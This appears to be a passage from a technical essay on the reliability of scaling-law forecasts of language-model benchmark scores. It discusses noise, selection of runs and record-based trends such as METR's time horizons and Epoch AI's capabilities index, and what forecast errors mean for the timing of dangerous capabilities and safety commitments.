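| Recipe, $-0.06$ | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| Wrong formula, $-0.39$ | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In percentage points, a given error in loss changes the score most in the steep middle of the curve. An error of 0.7%, which is good by the standards of the published tests, moves a score of 50% by 3.5 points. On a logit scale, the same error shifts the score equally everywhere on the curve, which is why the recipe error triples a score of 5%. For a capability that is just emerging, a change that large can determine whether the result is treated as a warning.

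The curve must also be estimated from data. Suppose a lab only has models that score up to 10%, and it estimates the curve's steepness as 18 when the true value is 20. If its curve is right at 10%, the lab will predict 45% for a model that actually scores 50%, even if it forecasts the loss perfectly.

*Language Models Scale Reliably* shows how much a prediction can depend on the highest-compute runs in the fit. Gadre and colleagues used an exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one, and predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within 0.05%. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, the prediction would have been off by 10.64%. That model used about ten times as much compute as all the runs in the loss fit combined.

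Predicting loss first and then abilities from that loss also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that this holds when the pretraining data stay the same, and their own models fell along common curves even with different architectures. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports a similar pattern for models trained on repeated or paraphrased text. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on downstream tasks.

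These findings are compatible if the relation between loss and score depends on the data and other parts of the recipe. A better data mixture can then cause two errors, because it makes the loss fall too steeply across the ladder and may change the score that goes with a given loss. A lab can test for the second effect with fairly little compute by training models on the old and new mixtures to the same loss and comparing their scores.

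### Why noisy scores make feedback worse

A lab could instead fit a law directly to scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes such a law to replace the usual two-step method, which predicts the probability of the correct answer from compute and then accuracy from that probability. Fitting scores directly avoids errors in the intermediate curve, but noise in the scores and any decisions based on them then affect the fit.

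The weights in a straight-line fit don't change if all distances shrink by the same factor, so we can use a ladder with steps of a quarter of a decade and a target two decades above the smallest run. With the curve used above, the true score rises from 1% at the smallest run to 50% at the target. Let the noise in each logit be 0.3, roughly the noise from a thousand independent questions at a score of 1%. The errors in the predicted logit are the same multiples of the noise as before, with the sign reversed because higher scores are better.

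| Decision based on early results | Predicted score from losses, $\sigma = 0.005$ | Predicted score from scores, noise 0.3 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer jump after a steep early trend | 48% | 44% | 50% |
| Best of 16, 4 and 1 runs | 37% | 17% | 50% |

Noise also changes how many decisions depend on luck. When the threshold for a longer jump is $4\sigma$ from the true slope, the bias is $0.014\sigma$. If the noise quadruples while the threshold stays fixed, the bias rises to $2.4$ times the original $\sigma$, about 170 times as much. A rule that adds little bias to fits of losses may therefore add much more to fits of noisier benchmark scores.

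Very low scores create a further selection problem, because a model that never succeeds has no measurable logit. For its forecast of GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, OpenAI limited the fit to problems that every model solved at least once within a large number of attempts. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, its measured rate, given at least one success, averages

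$$\frac{p}{1 - (1-p)^n}.$$

With 1,000 attempts, this estimate is 58% too high for $p = 0.1\%$ and almost exactly right for $p = 1\%$. The smallest models therefore look better than they are, which makes the trend too flat and the forecast too low.

OpenAI also sorted the problems into six difficulty groups based on the smaller models' performance. It reported that forecasts from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The sorting could have contributed, since some problems probably ended up in the easiest group because the smaller models got lucky on them.

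### How well researchers predict scores today

Averages over many tasks are far more predictable than individual tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Gadre and colleagues trained, the prediction error on the 17-task average was between 0.05% and 2.94%, depending on the training text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the error ranged from 26% to 82%. Errors on individual tasks can cancel in an average, so an accurate prediction of the average is only weak evidence that predictions of any one capability will be accurate.

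The 17 tasks were also chosen because at least one model of about 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance on them. That rule makes sense for finding a measurable trend, and Gadre and colleagues checked that adding harder tasks didn't invalidate their results. But the rule excludes abilities that appear only in larger models, which are often the ones a safety team wants to forecast.

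Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a linear law only 39% of the time. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely. Their result concerns a linear form, so it doesn't rule out better predictions with more flexible methods.

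*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. However, it needs the model's earlier scores, which a lab doesn't have when deciding whether to start a training run. Marin also forecasts scores on three benchmarks for its Delphi models, with a two-step method that uses its own runs and other released models.

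### Trends across released models

Some forecasts compare models released by different developers instead of using a ladder. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A single measure of general capability explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within most families whose compute was known, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then used S-shaped curves to predict performance on harder tasks from this measure. For example, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

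This approach removes some of the confounding by recipe because it lets each family have its own efficiency in turning compute into capability. It can't reveal which models the developers trained and didn't release. If developers release the best-scoring of several candidates and search more widely over time, luck makes the trend too steep. Outsiders generally can't find out how many candidates there were.

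*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks at the best performance attainable for a given amount of compute, not the average. This makes sense for a developer that expects to use a good recipe, but the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A boundary that follows the highest score also rises wherever researchers have tested more models. A boundary drawn at a fixed percentile doesn't depend on the number of models in this way, though noise still pushes a high percentile upwards. The paper also cites evidence that post-training on benchmark tasks can confound trends over time.

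### Records and the number of models tested

A trend through record scores has the same weakness. Suppose there is no progress, and each model's score is the same true ability plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The expected record is still above the true ability, by $0.56s$ after two models and $1.42s$ after eight, the same amounts as for the best of several seeds. Testing more models can raise the record but never lower it, even though ability stays the same.

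When models really improve, older ones no longer contend for the record, and the record's excess stops growing as long as about the same number of rivals are tested in each period. The slope is then roughly right, although the level is too high. If the number of equally good rivals instead grows from two to eight, the excess rises by $0.86s$, all of which looks like progress.

Two widely used measures of AI progress follow leading models in this way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It fits its trend to models that were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Epoch AI reports how fast the best score is growing.

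METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. To see how much records could matter, suppose the noise in a horizon is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, and the number of close rivals grows from two to eight over two years. The records then gain an extra 0.43 doublings, so a true doubling time of 94 days would look like 89. Errors in the tasks affect every model, so they have little effect on which model holds the record, but they can still change the slope if they are larger for long tasks.

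The choice of starting date has a much larger effect. Over two years, the horizon grows 13-fold with a doubling time of 196 days, 48-fold with 131 days, and about 290-fold with 89 days. These differences come from fitting different parts of the same series. They aren't evidence that developers' decisions about what to train have biased the data, because those decisions were the same for every window.

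Analysts can also introduce bias by choosing which time window to fit after seeing the results. If the true trend is constant and an analyst always reports the steeper of the full-series slope and the recent slope, the reported slope is too steep by an average of 0.4 standard deviations of the difference between the two slopes. But if progress has sped up, the full series underestimates the current rate, and using it just to avoid selection would be a mistake.

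Epoch AI's index is evidence that the acceleration is real. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index combines many benchmarks, so noise in any one of them matters less. However, the two measures cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

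The most recent measurements also need care. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. If that reduction grew steadily from zero to 20% over two years, it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. A measurement at that limit is evidence that the horizon has grown, but adds little information about how fast.

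Both trends use calendar time instead of compute. They therefore combine the effects of larger runs, better recipes and post-training, and cannot show what would happen if compute growth slowed.

### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

For safety, the direction of a forecast error matters as much as its size. If the predicted loss is too high, the model will be more capable than expected, and a dangerous ability may appear before safeguards are ready. If the predicted loss is too low, the ability will appear later than expected.

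The next table gives the direction of the main errors. The times assume, for illustration, that reaching a particular loss is enough for the capability, that $\gamma = 0.05$, and that the compute of the developer's largest run triples every year.

| Error in the forecast | The capability appears | Size in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer jump after a steep early slope | Earlier than predicted | About a month |
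| More tries for small models than for large ones | Earlier | About six months |
| Recipe gains read as gains from compute, then no further gains | Later | About 13 months |
| Straight line when the loss has a floor | Later, or never | The predicted loss of 1.19 is below the floor |
| Floor set too high | Earlier | Depends on the floor |
| Fixed-recipe forecast followed by a better recipe or post-training | Earlier | Depends on the improvement |
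| Publication of steep ladders only | Later | About seven months |
| Record scores from a growing number of models | Later | Depends on the noise |

The rule for choosing run sizes can reverse the effect in the table's first row, so a lab needs to know its own rule before it can apply the table. In the example with a wrong formula, the error is large enough that the later arrival it implies would outweigh the other effects. This shouldn't reassure a safety team, because a lab that uses a formula with a floor has removed that error and may be left with the ones that imply earlier arrival.

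An ordinary confidence interval isn't enough either, because its misses can fall mostly on one side. After the short step in the placement example, most misses are cases where the model is more capable than the interval allows.

Suppose a developer plans extra security if it expects a model to succeed on more than 10% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the model's true success rate will be 15%, then with the best-of-many error and the S-shaped curve used above, the developer predicts 9.5% and leaves its security unchanged. With the recipe error, it would predict 15% for a model that really scores 5%, and spend money on precautions it doesn't yet need. The overestimate is usually easier to correct, because a test of the finished model reveals it before anyone comes to harm. The same test would reveal the underestimate, but perhaps too late to protect the model during training.

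Improvements made after pretraining make forecasts more likely to underestimate performance. Prescriptive Scaling notes that post-training can substantially shift performance without changing pretraining compute. A forecast fitted to models before post-training can therefore be accurate for those models but too low for the product. The developer should fit and test the scaling law with the post-training and tools it expects to use, or add an explicit margin for them to the forecast.

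OpenAI argued in the GPT-4 report that predicting capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. It planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk their existing models have reached, and to explaining the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The code doesn't require them to use a scaling law, but if they do, errors in the law will affect the estimate.

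A useful estimate of this kind gives the earliest plausible date as well as the most likely one. It states how the developer chose the runs, which recipe improvements it expects, and how the date changes under a different formula or starting year. The developer should also test intermediate checkpoints during the large run. If a checkpoint is close to the threshold, the developer should act on that result even if the forecast date is a year away.
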